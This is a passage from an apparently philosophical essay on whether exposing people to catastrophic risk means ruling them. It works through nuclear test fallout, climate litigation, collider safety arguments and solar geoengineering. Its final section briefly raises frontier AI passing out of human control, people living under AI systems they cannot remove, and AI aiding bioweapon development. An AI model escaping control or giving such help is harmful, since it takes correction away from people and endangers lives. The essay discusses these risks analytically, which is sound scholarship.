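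The French government restated Australia's claim in a White Book as a right to refuse any risk that did not bring adequate advantages. Barwick thought this was a misreading, because Australia was claiming that it alone should decide the matter. On his reading, the complaint was about losing a decision, so it would be just as strong if the particles were harmless, whereas a complaint about risk gets stronger as the danger grows.

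The size of the danger was disputed. Australia's own radiation advisory committee had reported four times between 1967 and 1972 that the fallout was too low to damage public health, and New Zealand's radiation laboratory agreed in 1972. In May 1973 French and Australian scientists met and agreed on how much fallout there had been, but not on how it would affect people's health. The exposure thesis requires that a risk decide people's basic life prospects. It is doubtful that the tests did this to people in Australia, so their case can't refute the thesis.

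Australia's argument could still help a defender of the thesis, who has to explain how someone can rule people without giving them orders. The defender could say that whoever creates the danger makes a decision that belongs to the people in danger. Oberdiek said something similar about individuals, but it sounds more plausible about a state, since deciding what may enter a country is a normal part of governing it.

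But people can override a government's decision without governing in its place. A smuggler who brings a banned drug into Sydney overrides parliament's decision to keep it out, but he does not become part of the Australian government. France's position was different in that police can arrest a smuggler, while no Australian official could do anything about Mururoa. France could choose the amount of fallout year after year, and Australians had to live with whatever it chose. This does look like settled power over one of the terms on which they lived, though a minor one if the advisory committee was right. Australia still decided everything else, including how much radiation its hospitals and factories could use.

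*Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro* treats the fallout more like a dispute between neighbours. Roman law let a landowner object when smoke, water or bits of stone came over from the next property. In 1941 a tribunal applied the same idea to a smelter at Trail in Canada, holding that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious and clearly proven injury in another. A Swiss court had stopped the canton of Aargau from using shooting ranges that endangered people in Solothurn until Aargau made them safe. De Castro concluded that Australia could ask the court to end the fallout. He left open whether the intrusion was unlawful in itself or, as France maintained, only if it did damage. This body of law gives Australia most of what it wanted without the need to argue that exposure to fallout amounts to being ruled.

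### An order, and a judgment that avoided the question

The judges expected to need a long time, and France was about to test again, so Australia asked for an interim order. Such an order is meant to protect what a party might lose for good before the court rules. On 22 June 1973, by eight votes to six, the court told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. It made a nearly identical order for New Zealand the same day, by the same vote, as Bishop (1973) records in a digest of the decision.

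The majority did not find that Australia had the right it claimed. The judges needed only to find that the court might have the power to hear the case and that the fallout might do irreparable damage. Irreversibility therefore gave them a reason to act early, much as it gives a careful government a reason to delay building a reactor. They would have had the same reason if the danger had come from a single accidental release that France could still prevent.

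In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto*, Ignacio-Pinto (1973), one of the six judges who voted against the order, objected that it put Australia's sovereignty above France's. He strongly opposed nuclear tests and accepted that Australians ran a considerable risk, but he thought each state could do as it liked on its own territory and had to pay for any damage afterwards. He argued that if a state could stop its neighbours from doing anything risky, every state could interfere in advance in every other state's affairs.

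The idea that exposure takes away a decision faces a serious difficulty. France's decision to test settles what Australians will breathe, but an Australian veto would settle what the French may do at Mururoa. If France rules Australians because its choice has effects in Australia, then an Australian veto would seem to make Australia the ruler of France. The two cases differ somewhat, because the veto would have left France free to test underground, as it soon did, while Australians had no other air to breathe. That difference is a good reason to give Australia the veto, but it concerns how much each side would lose rather than who rules whom.

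Ignacio-Pinto also pointed out that Australia had let Britain test nuclear weapons at Maralinga in South Australia, and that Mururoa was more than 6,000 kilometres away. Australia could easily answer that a right to decide includes the right to accept British tests and refuse French ones. But Maralinga shows that this right belonged to a government, since Britain had the consent of the Australian government but not of the Aboriginal people whose land it used. The people who lived closest to Mururoa were French citizens, with no state of their own that could sue. So even if France did take a decision away from Australia, a further argument would be needed to show that it thereby ruled individual Australians.

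France refused to take part in the proceedings and ignored the order. It carried out 12 tests in 1973 and 1974. On 8 June 1974, the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground once that summer's series was over. Other French authorities made similar statements in the following months.

In December the International Court of Justice (1974) decided by nine votes to six that it no longer had anything to rule on. The majority held that Australia's real aim had been to stop the atmospheric tests, and that France's public statements legally bound it to stop them. Since Australia had got what it wanted, the majority saw no need to decide whether it had been entitled to it.

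All six dissenters thought the case should go on. Onyeama and colleagues objected that Australia had asked mainly for a declaration that the tests were unlawful, and also for an order to end them. A promise about 1975 could not settle whether the 12 tests since the start of the case had been lawful, and Australia might later want compensation for them. De Castro doubted that France had made a binding promise, because a government can announce its intentions without giving up the right to change them. Australia could not simply bring a new case, because France had by then withdrawn from the treaty on which the case depended.

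No judge ruled on decisional sovereignty. Onyeama and colleagues called a state's rights over its territory "elemental" and thought Australia obviously had an interest in defending them. But they said the court would need a full hearing to decide whether those rights included decisional sovereignty and whether Australia had to prove any damage. Barwick agreed that the claim deserved a hearing but did not say it would succeed.

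New Zealand tried to reopen its own case in 1995, when France resumed underground tests. The court refused because the earlier judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1995) argues that if New Zealand's grievance was radioactive contamination, it made little difference whether France caused it by exploding bombs above the sea or beneath it.

A defender of the exposure thesis could find some support in how the dispute ended. France decided that Australians would live with fallout and later reversed that decision. Australia protested and sued, but made neither decision. This fairly describes how unequal the two countries were, but it omits that France wanted nothing from Australia. Unlike the man in the powder room, France did not use the danger to obtain a trade agreement or a change in Australian policy, and its ministers would presumably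 have been happy if the wind had blown the other way. Once the judges had held France to its word, it was no longer free to go back on it, so whatever power it had held over its neighbours was smaller after the case than before.

### What jurisdiction means in Strasbourg

Forest fires in Portugal killed more than 60 people in June 2017 and about 45 more that October. Six young Portuguese, the youngest born in 2012, later sued Portugal and 32 other countries, including Germany, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom, over climate change at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. According to the court's summary of their evidence in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), ash from the fires had covered the garden of three of them, and smoke had kept one of them out of school for several days. They found it hard to sleep or go outside during heatwaves, and they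 feared for the families they hoped to have. They accused the 33 states of permitting emissions at home, exporting fossil fuels, importing goods whose production caused emissions, and letting their companies extract fuel abroad or pay for its extraction.

Three of the applicants wrote that they might spend time abroad but that Portugal was their home and they would probably live most of their lives there. They could not have escaped climate change by moving, because it affects every country. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit also stays in the air for centuries.

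The European Convention on Human Rights obliges each state to secure certain rights to everyone within its "jurisdiction", which may not include everyone the state might harm. Jurisdiction here means a relation between a state and a person, not a court's authority to hear a case. A state owes a person duties under the Convention only if this relation holds, so judges have to decide whether it does before they ask whether the state has treated her badly.

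People are normally within the jurisdiction of the state whose territory they are in. The Strasbourg court makes exceptions for people abroad, mainly where a state controls the area they are in, as an occupying army does, or where its agents have a person in their power, for instance because they have arrested her. In all these situations, the state or its agents can usually give orders and enforce them. The legal philosopher Samantha Besson has argued that jurisdiction in this sense is practical political authority over people. If she is right, asking whether someone is within a state's jurisdiction is very close to asking whether the state rules that person.

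Being put in mortal danger by a state has not been enough to bring people within its jurisdiction. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a television station in Belgrade and killed 16 people. A survivor and relatives of the dead complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected the case in 2001 because the victims had not been within the jurisdiction of the countries that bombed them. The court refused to accept that a state's jurisdiction extends to anyone in the world whom its actions harm.

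### Control over persons and control over interests

The Portuguese applicants argued that Germany and Norway controlled their interests, meaning the things the Convention protects, such as life, health and enjoyment of their homes. Neither state had arrested them or occupied their villages, but each, they said, helped determine how dangerous Portuguese summers would become by deciding how much to emit. They also argued that the threat was so grave, and so unlike ordinary pollution, that the court should treat their case as exceptional.

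The judges agreed that states ultimately control the emissions on their territory, that these emissions contribute to harm in other countries, and that climate change threatens humanity's existence as few other problems do. But they held unanimously that none of this could create a new kind of jurisdiction. Under their earlier decisions, a state had to control the person, and control over her interests was not enough.

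The judges also worried that if emitting greenhouse gases counted as control, a European state would owe duties under the Convention to people almost anywhere in the world, without being able to foresee to whom. They thought this would turn a human rights treaty among European states into a global climate treaty, which its members had never agreed to.

The applicants lived in Portugal and were therefore within its jurisdiction. University College Cork's *Agostinho v Portugal* explains that their complaint against Portugal also failed, because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts before applying, which the Convention requires.

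The worry about unlimited reach is weaker than it looks when the duty is to emit less. A duty to educate every child in the world would cost a state more with each additional child, but cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs the same whether it protects a thousand people or a billion. The worry is more convincing when applied to the test the applicants proposed, control over interests, because states have such control in areas other than the climate. A government that bans grain exports may raise the price of bread in Cairo, and a central bank that raises interest rates may put people out of work in Argentina. If these decisions brought everyone whose interests they affected within the state's jurisdiction, the court would face the same difficulty as those who would give a vote to everyone affected by a decision.

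On the same day, the court held that Switzerland had violated the Convention by doing too little about climate change, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) describes the case as a landmark. A woman in Basel can therefore benefit from a duty under the Convention that Switzerland does not owe to a woman a few kilometres away in Germany. Both women are equally exposed to warming from Swiss emissions, so the difference must be that Switzerland governs Basel.

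A contributor to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog finds it odd that a state may be responsible under general international law for emissions that harm people abroad, yet has no duties to those people under the Convention. This does seem odd if jurisdiction is meant to identify everyone a state must not harm. A foreigner has as strong a claim as a citizen not to be killed, and the people in the Belgrade television station had that claim whether or not NATO countries governed them. It seems less odd if the Convention mainly sets out what states owe to the people they govern, who can also demand fair trials, free elections and decent prisons.

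The court's distinction between persons and interests supports the ordinary view that these states do not rule the applicants. So does the fact that none of the 33 states had much control over the danger. Together they produced well under a fifth of the world's greenhouse gases, and Malta's share was so small that shutting down every engine on the island would not have made Portuguese summers cooler. The danger as a whole may determine what kind of life the applicants can have, but no single state determines how great it will be, whereas France controlled its own nuclear explosions. The exposure is also mutual, because Portugal emits too. If control over interests amounted to rule, Portugal and Germany would each rule the other's children.

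A defender of the thesis could answer that people can be subject to a collective ruler, such as a council, whose members need not control anything alone. But a council makes decisions together. The 33 states acted together to the extent that they had made many agreements about emissions by 2020. They did not include China and the United States, the world's largest emitters, and no collective body chose the climate that results from everybody's emissions.

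### Control over the source

Other human rights bodies have accepted much of what Strasbourg refused. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the human rights treaty of the Americas, answered a request from Colombia, which was worried about large construction projects around the Caribbean. The court advised that people abroad are within a state's jurisdiction if the state effectively controls an activity on its territory that causes a violation of their rights. The state must control the factory or oil rig, for example, but need not control the people harmed.

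The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child applied this idea to climate change in 2021. Sixteen children, including Chiara Sacchi of Argentina and Greta Thunberg of Sweden, had complained about Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The committee found that the children were within the jurisdiction of all five states. It reasoned that each state could regulate the emissions on its territory, that those emissions contributed to harm the state could reasonably foresee, and that the children had given sufficient evidence that they were suffering from it. The children still lost because they had not first tried the courts of the five countries, which is also why the Portuguese later lost against Portugal. The judges in Strasbourg knew about both decisions but said that those decisions relied on a different notion of jurisdiction.

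The committee found that Germany had jurisdiction over children in Nigeria and the Marshall Islands, but nothing in its reasoning implies that Germany ruled them. Control over a source of harm is a sensible ground for a duty, because whoever runs a factory is usually best placed to stop it from poisoning people. The careless smoker on the ship likewise had a duty to put out his pipe, although he did not rule the other passengers.

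The duties these bodies recognise are also narrower than those of a government to its own people. A state must regulate dangerous activities, assess their effects and prevent serious harm abroad. The Inter-American Court added that people in other countries should be able to use the state's courts if its activities threaten them, but it did not say that they should be able to vote in its elections. The Dutch neighbour of the German reactor had obtained roughly the same access to courts.

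The committee's finding does not show that the children were subject to large emitters. The committee would have reached the same result if a chemical plant in one country had leaked once into a river that flowed into another, provided that the first country could have foreseen and prevented the leak. A single accident like that would involve no continuing power over anyone. The committee may still have seen the children as living under the power of large emitters, and some of the sixteen may have felt that way. The lack of a vote as a remedy would not count against this reading, since children cannot vote anywhere.

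### The advisory opinions of 2025

The International Court of Justice returned to harm across borders in July 2025, when it answered the UN General Assembly's questions about climate change. It advised unanimously that every state has a duty under customary international law to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, whichever climate treaties it has signed. A state that breaks this duty may have to stop what it is doing and, if there is a sufficiently close causal link, make good the damage. It can't use other states' emissions as an excuse.

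The court also held that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so any state can hold another responsible for a breach. In 1974, De Castro had denied that Australia had the right to speak for the international community about the freedom of the seas. At least on the climate, a state no longer has to show that it has suffered more than others in order to complain, though it would have to show this to obtain compensation for itself.

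This makes the legal position of exposed countries much stronger, but it helps exposed people less. Only states can bring cases in The Hague, and the court did not settle when a human rights treaty protects people outside a state's territory. Its opinion also does not oblige the judges in Strasbourg to change their position. The six Portuguese applicants could now more easily argue that Germany owes the world a duty to reduce its emissions, but they would still have to explain why Germany owes that duty to them under the Convention.

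The Inter-American Court published its own opinion on the climate emergency in the same month, at the request of Chile and Colombia. It recognised a right to a healthy climate. It also said that international law absolutely forbids human conduct that could irreversibly damage the shared ecosystem on which life depends, and that this is one of the few rules, like the ban on slavery, that no treaty can set aside.

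A rule belongs in the same group as the bans on slavery and genocide because the conduct it forbids is terrible and universally unacceptable. A defender of the exposure thesis might point to slavery, since a slave has a master, but people who commit genocide need not rule their victims. The Inter-American Court forbade the damage more strictly because nobody could undo it, and did not need to find that those who caused it governed anyone. The prohibition would also apply to a state that damaged only an uninhabited part of the ocean on which other life depended.

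### Jurisdiction as evidence

A finding of jurisdiction is often good evidence that a state rules someone. In the 1990s the European Court of Human Rights held that northern Cyprus was within Turkey's jurisdiction because Turkish troops controlled it. The judges considered the soldiers, the checkpoints and a local administration that depended on Turkey, the same evidence a political theorist would have used to decide who ruled there.

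But a person can be within a state's jurisdiction without being governed by it. In 2006 two men poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who had fled to Britain, by putting radioactive polonium in a pot of tea at a London hotel. The European Court of Human Rights decided in 2021 that they had acted for the Russian state and that Litvinenko had been within Russia's jurisdiction, because its agents had physical control over his life. His family was surely entitled to complain against Russia. It would be strange, though, to say that Russia governed him at that moment. He was obeying nobody, he did not know that anyone had him in their power, and the men wanted only to kill him. He could not escape the danger, nobody could undo it, and his life depended on it, so his case looks like a counterexample to the exposure thesis. A defender of the thesis could reply that Russia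 had threatened its exiles for years and that many of them lived differently because of it. That would be a reason to say that Russia had some power over how exiles lived, but this power would come from the lasting threat, not from the poisoning itself.

A court can also fail to find jurisdiction where one country does rule people in another. If a powerful country in effect wrote a weak country's laws through a trade agreement that the weak country could not refuse, judges who looked for foreign soldiers or arrests by foreign officials would find neither.

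A refusal is therefore weaker evidence than a finding, particularly when judges have other reasons to refuse. The Strasbourg court's fear that the Convention would have no limits is a good reason for caution about a treaty that only European states have signed. But it has no bearing on who has power over whom, because a state can have power over any number of people. The judges' other reason is stronger because it concerns the relation between the applicants and the states they had sued. Germany and Norway could each make the heat in Portugal slightly worse, but neither could tell the six applicants what to do or decide alone how hot their summers would be.

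## Particle colliders and solar geoengineering: universal exposure with and without continuing control

A single laboratory can switch on a machine that some people think might destroy the Earth, whereas no country can decide alone how hot Portuguese summers will be. In 2000 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began smashing gold nuclei together in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started up the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. If either machine had caused the kind of disaster its critics feared, everyone would have died, wherever they lived.

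### Strangelets and black holes

The alarm about RHIC spread in July 1999, when the *Sunday Times* in London ran a story headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), everything in the story had already appeared in *Scientific American* or the *Physical Review*. The physicist Frank Wilczek had called such a disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) records that his comments only brought more inquiries from journalists.

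The main worry was strange matter. Ordinary matter consists of electrons and two types of quark, and strange matter would also contain a third type of quark. If a small lump of it, a "strangelet", were stable and negatively charged, it would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, turn them into strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent lists the conditions this would require. Strange matter would have to be stable, and so would lumps of it (strangelets) with a negative charge. The collider would have to be able to make such a strangelet, which would have to survive the collisions that slowed it down and then fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Kent reports that physicists generally accept the theoretical arguments against negatively charged strangelets and against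 RHIC being able to make them. Experiments at Brookhaven and CERN had also searched for strangelets and found none.

Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to examine the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the proposed mechanisms. It also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic ray strikes, many with far more energy than a collider can produce. The comparison is imperfect, because the debris from a cosmic ray flies on at high speed and may not react with anything, while two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet moving slowly. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore studied cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and blow them up. Dar's group used the number of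 exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that a year of running RHIC had less than a two-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous strangelet.

Such calculations were less reassuring than they seemed because, as Kent had argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), they might not cover strangelets with particularly unlucky properties, although the theoretical arguments against such strangelets would still stand. He later quoted a published claim that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the yearly risk were two in a billion, running a collider for that long would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

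At the LHC, people worried more about black holes. Under some theories, the LHC could make microscopic ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed that radiation. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied with a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Several different theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. If they did not decay, they should at least keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe. Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks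 in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### How far to trust a tiny number

A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value. A safety report that arrives at it has really given the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

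P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report's figure, P(X | A), is one in a billion, and its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it does, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's own figure, and expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

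A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is plausible. Dar's calculation takes about 30 steps, and even if each had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, the whole would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. The physicists' argument did contain a flaw. They had reasoned from the Earth's survival, but even if planets were often destroyed, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

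The least certain number in the calculation is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what it is. A mistake in a proof that something cannot happen does not make it likely to happen. A killer strangelet requires five unlikely things to be true at once. If each independently had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of all five would be one in ten billion, even without a safety report. However, a single mistake in the underlying theory could make several of them true together, so this figure may be too low. Ord and colleagues recommend several independent arguments and praise Giddings and Mangano for providing them. In 2008, they still thought CERN needed further work on the chance of error before it could rely on the report.

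### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had earlier sued over RHIC, and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the LHC. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson writes that the dispute produced "the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction". A judge would have had to weigh the possible end of the world against a delay to an experiment, using evidence that only specialists could follow.

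The judge in Hawaii dismissed the case that September before getting that far, because the United States had paid for only a small part of the LHC and did not control it. An appeal failed in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to order CERN's member states to delay the collider's start. In 2010 the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted Germany to act against the experiments. It held that she had to explain how the disaster might happen and could not rely on its size alone.

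CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from lawsuits, so a person in Peru who distrusted its safety report had even less recourse than the Dutch neighbour of a German reactor. She might have a complaint about this lack of recourse on Pettit's account of domination. But CERN had to answer to its member governments, which could cut off its funding.

### Why CERN does not rule the world

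Hardly anyone says that CERN rules the world, and the obvious explanation is that its collider poses so little danger. A one-in-a-billion risk doesn't determine anyone's basic life prospects, so the exposure thesis doesn't apply to the real LHC, and the LHC can't be a counterexample to it.

We can test whether the low probability is the whole explanation by raising it. Suppose the LHC had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the Earth on the day it started, its directors knew this, and nobody could stop them in time. Starting it would be one of the worst wrongs in history, with 800 million expected deaths, and the case would meet all the conditions of the exposure thesis. Yet the day before, a baker in Lima would open her shop under the same laws as always. The directors would be putting her in terrible danger, but they would not rule her, because they would want nothing from her and nothing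 she did would make any difference to them.

Suppose the directors offer to leave the machine off if every government obeys them. They would then have the same hold over the world as the man in the powder room had over the ship. If the risk were one in a billion, the same demand would get them very little. Someone who would pay 10,000 dollars to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would, at that rate, pay one cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The probability of disaster affects how much someone can get by threatening it, but people exposed to even a great danger have no orders to follow unless someone issues them.

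CERN has continuing control over its collider, which it can switch off or run for another year. But it cannot use the collider to adjust how anyone lives. Unless a disaster happens, people live just as they would have without the machine, and a disaster would kill everyone.

### A billionaire with a gun in Texas

Someone who controlled the Earth's temperature could change people's lives without ending them. Fung and Gray (2024) open *The All-Affected Principle* with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the upper atmosphere from Texas. Some regions get milder weather, and others suffer worse storms. Texas doesn't care, and the federal government barely notices. Another country eventually sends soldiers to stop him in the name of "climate peacekeeping". Fung and Gray then imagine a well-governed United States whose people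 expected to benefit and supported him. The all-affected principle implies that the rest of the world should still have a say.

The gun is fictional, but scientists take the method seriously. Large volcanic eruptions throw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight into space. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, the Earth cooled by a little over half a degree Celsius, according to Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026). Aircraft could produce a similar effect by spraying reflective particles, and spraying more would cool the planet more. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) puts the direct cost at about 5 to 50 billion dollars a year.

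The sprayed particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Suppose greenhouse gases would have warmed the planet by 3 degrees and spraying has held the warming to 1.5. If the spraying suddenly stopped, the planet could warm by much of the other 1.5 degrees within years rather than over several decades. Farmers, cities and forests would have little time to adapt to this "termination shock".

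Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argue that a few fairly simple policies could keep this risk low. They expect that temperatures would take some months to start rising quickly, and that any country with spare equipment could resume the spraying in that time. McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that whoever owned the spare equipment would have "immense global power" and a reason to sabotage the original equipment so that they could take over. This may be too gloomy, since countries with their own equipment would also depend less on a single operator. But she is right that the policy would protect people from the shock by giving somebody else control over their climate.

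### Who could take control of the temperature

So far nobody has that control. The company closest to McHooligan's approach is Make Sunsets, a small American startup that releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits". The company was still launching balloons in mid-2025, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Its balloons carry far too little sulphur dioxide to have a noticeable effect on the climate.

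Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised 75 million dollars to develop reflective particles and equipment for spraying them from aircraft. The company wants governments as its customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), and Infostart reported in January 2026 that it had no current plans to deploy the technology itself. In March 2026, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* reported that the company planned outdoor experiments from as early as April, and quoted critics who think it is moving too fast and should say more about its materials. Countries have agreed to a de facto moratorium on large-scale use under the UN biodiversity convention, but it does not clearly forbid small commercial experiments.

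States have mostly kept to research. Francis and Lenzi note in *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice* that Britain's research agency ARIA is pursuing open-air experiments. In September 2026 the research organisation Reflective published a plan of 45 research activities. Gruener wrote in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that nobody could yet say whether the world could ever use solar geoengineering responsibly. Two months later Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders.

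Experts differ on how likely someone like McHooligan is to emerge. Floyd (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering*, thinks it increasingly likely that one actor or a small coalition will use the technology. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. These views are compatible if the coalition consists of powerful states. A state with an air force to protect its aircraft would be much harder to stop than McHooligan with his gun in Texas.

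### Smith on domination

In *Who May Geoengineer* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith applies the idea of domination to the climate. He says that one party dominates another by exercising arbitrary superior power over it. Power is arbitrary if its holder does not have to answer to anyone, even if he uses it well. Smith adds that weak people may escape domination by living too far away for the powerful to reach. Solar geoengineering would remove that protection, since particles in the stratosphere spread around the world. Even a benevolent geoengineer could therefore dominate a fishing village on a distant island.

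Smith argues that rich, high-emitting countries already dominate poor ones, and thinks cooling the planet might be justified as a revolution against this unjust global order. He imagines a country called Oceania that starts spraying to avoid disappearing under the sea. He doesn't think Oceania can call this self-defence, because the change in rainfall could ruin innocent people in Africa and Asia. The revolution he describes is a "one-off deployment" that would change the terms on which countries negotiate.

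If "one-off" meant a single flight, it would hardly achieve this, because the cooling would soon fade and the rich countries could wait. To bargain with them, Oceania would have to be able to continue, increase or stop the spraying. That ability might free its people from one form of domination, but a farmer in the Sahel whose rains failed would then depend on Oceania as well. In *Who May Geoengineer II*, Smith argues that the countries with the best claim to act, such as the Marshall Islands, are also the least able to. They could ask a richer partner to act for them, but he doubts that the Marshall Islands could control the European Union or SpaceX.

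Horton and colleagues argue, against critics, that solar geoengineering can be democratic even though nobody could opt out of it. They say democracy has never let people opt out of individual policies. A factory owner who votes against a pollution law must still obey it. They also point out that countries could share control, as they did when they agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals.

This is a good reply to the claim that a lack of exit makes a decision undemocratic, but it leaves open whether those who control the temperature would be ruling others. Horton and colleagues use examples such as taxation and conscription, in which a state plainly rules people and may do so legitimately. They also accept that one country acting against the wishes of the others would threaten democracy, because it would deny people a meaningful part in decisions that greatly affect them. Their defence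 does not apply to an operator like McHooligan.

### A gamble and a lever

If McHooligan shifts the monsoon, a rice farmer in Punjab has to plant later or lose her crop, even though he never tells her when to plant, and next year he may shift it again. Starting a dangerous collider exposes people to a one-off gamble. Someone with continuing control can set and reset the conditions people live under, which is closer to ruling them. France could also vary the fallout over Australia from year to year, but the fallout was an unwanted by-product of its nuclear tests, whereas McHooligan chooses the temperature because he wants everyone to live with it.

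But continuing control over something that affects other people does not always make them subject to whoever has it. The US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions affect jobs and prices in many other countries, but few people would say that it rules them. Their governments can offset some of the effects by changing their own interest rates or letting their currencies fall. A government could not keep its own country's temperature unchanged while the rest of the planet cooled. It could still attack the equipment, as the foreign soldiers do in the novel, or perhaps release gases that warm the planet again. McHooligan's power would therefore become settled only if he could stop others from undoing what he did.

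A person controlling solar geoengineering could choose how much sunlight to block, but not exactly where it would rain. If a farmer's crop failed, the cause might be his ignorance rather than a choice he had made about her. If better climate models let him avoid droughts, she would be safer, but he would have more control over how she lived.

### A deployment that someone abandons

Suppose McHooligan fires sulphur for one year and then takes the gun apart. The Earth cools a little and then warms again, much as it did after Pinatubo erupted. Some harvests may fail, and he would be to blame for the deaths that followed, but he would not rule the victims, just as a reckless driver does not rule the people he kills.

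The result is different if he keeps firing for forty years while emissions continue, and then destroys the gun. Temperatures then rise sharply. People cannot escape the heat, nobody can bring back those it kills, and it shapes the lives of many others. Their exposure is far worse than it was while he was firing, but he has less power over them. For forty years governments had good reason to humour him, because he could threaten to stop. He can no longer make that threat, just as the passenger who has already dropped the match can no longer threaten to drop it.

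If he stopped firing but kept the gun, he could spend the few months before the heat returned demanding almost anything in exchange for starting again. Someone who had played no part in the original deployment could make the same demands if they had the necessary equipment, and so could gain something close to rule over people they had never put in danger.

Smith argued in 2012 that a generation that relied on spraying aerosols instead of cutting its emissions would dominate its descendants, who would have to keep spraying or suffer rapid warming. The descendants would certainly have a complaint, but once their predecessors had died, only they could decide how much to spray, so it would be odd to say that their predecessors still dominated them.

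A deployment that nobody could stop is harder to judge. Suppose McHooligan plans to launch a sunshade, set to the temperature he prefers, that nobody, including him, could reach for ten thousand years. Before the launch, he would have enormous power over governments, which would send envoys to Texas to plead for a warmer or cooler planet. Afterwards, he would have to live in the climate he had chosen, like everyone else, and could no longer change it at anyone's request.

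## Frontier AI in 2026: how far the exposure is inescapable and irreversible

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of the day. Their systems write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work as "agents", which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Some of these companies' own leaders think such systems could, like McHooligan's hypothetical sunshade, pass out of everyone's control for good.

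Two publications from 2026 describe the dangers in detail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people who work for the developers, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

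Catastrophic AI risk covers at least three outcomes: someone might use AI to kill a great many people, AI might cause human extinction, or people might survive but live under AI systems, or rulers equipped with them, that they could never remove. Before asking whether the danger makes anyone a subject of the developers, we need to know how far people could avoid each outcome, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is.

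### Mass harm through misuse

The most discussed misuse of AI is engineering a pandemic. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems can already give expert-level laboratory instructions and details about dangerous pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The evidence shows that dangerous knowledge is easier to get, but not how likely an attack is, because it is hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds novices back.

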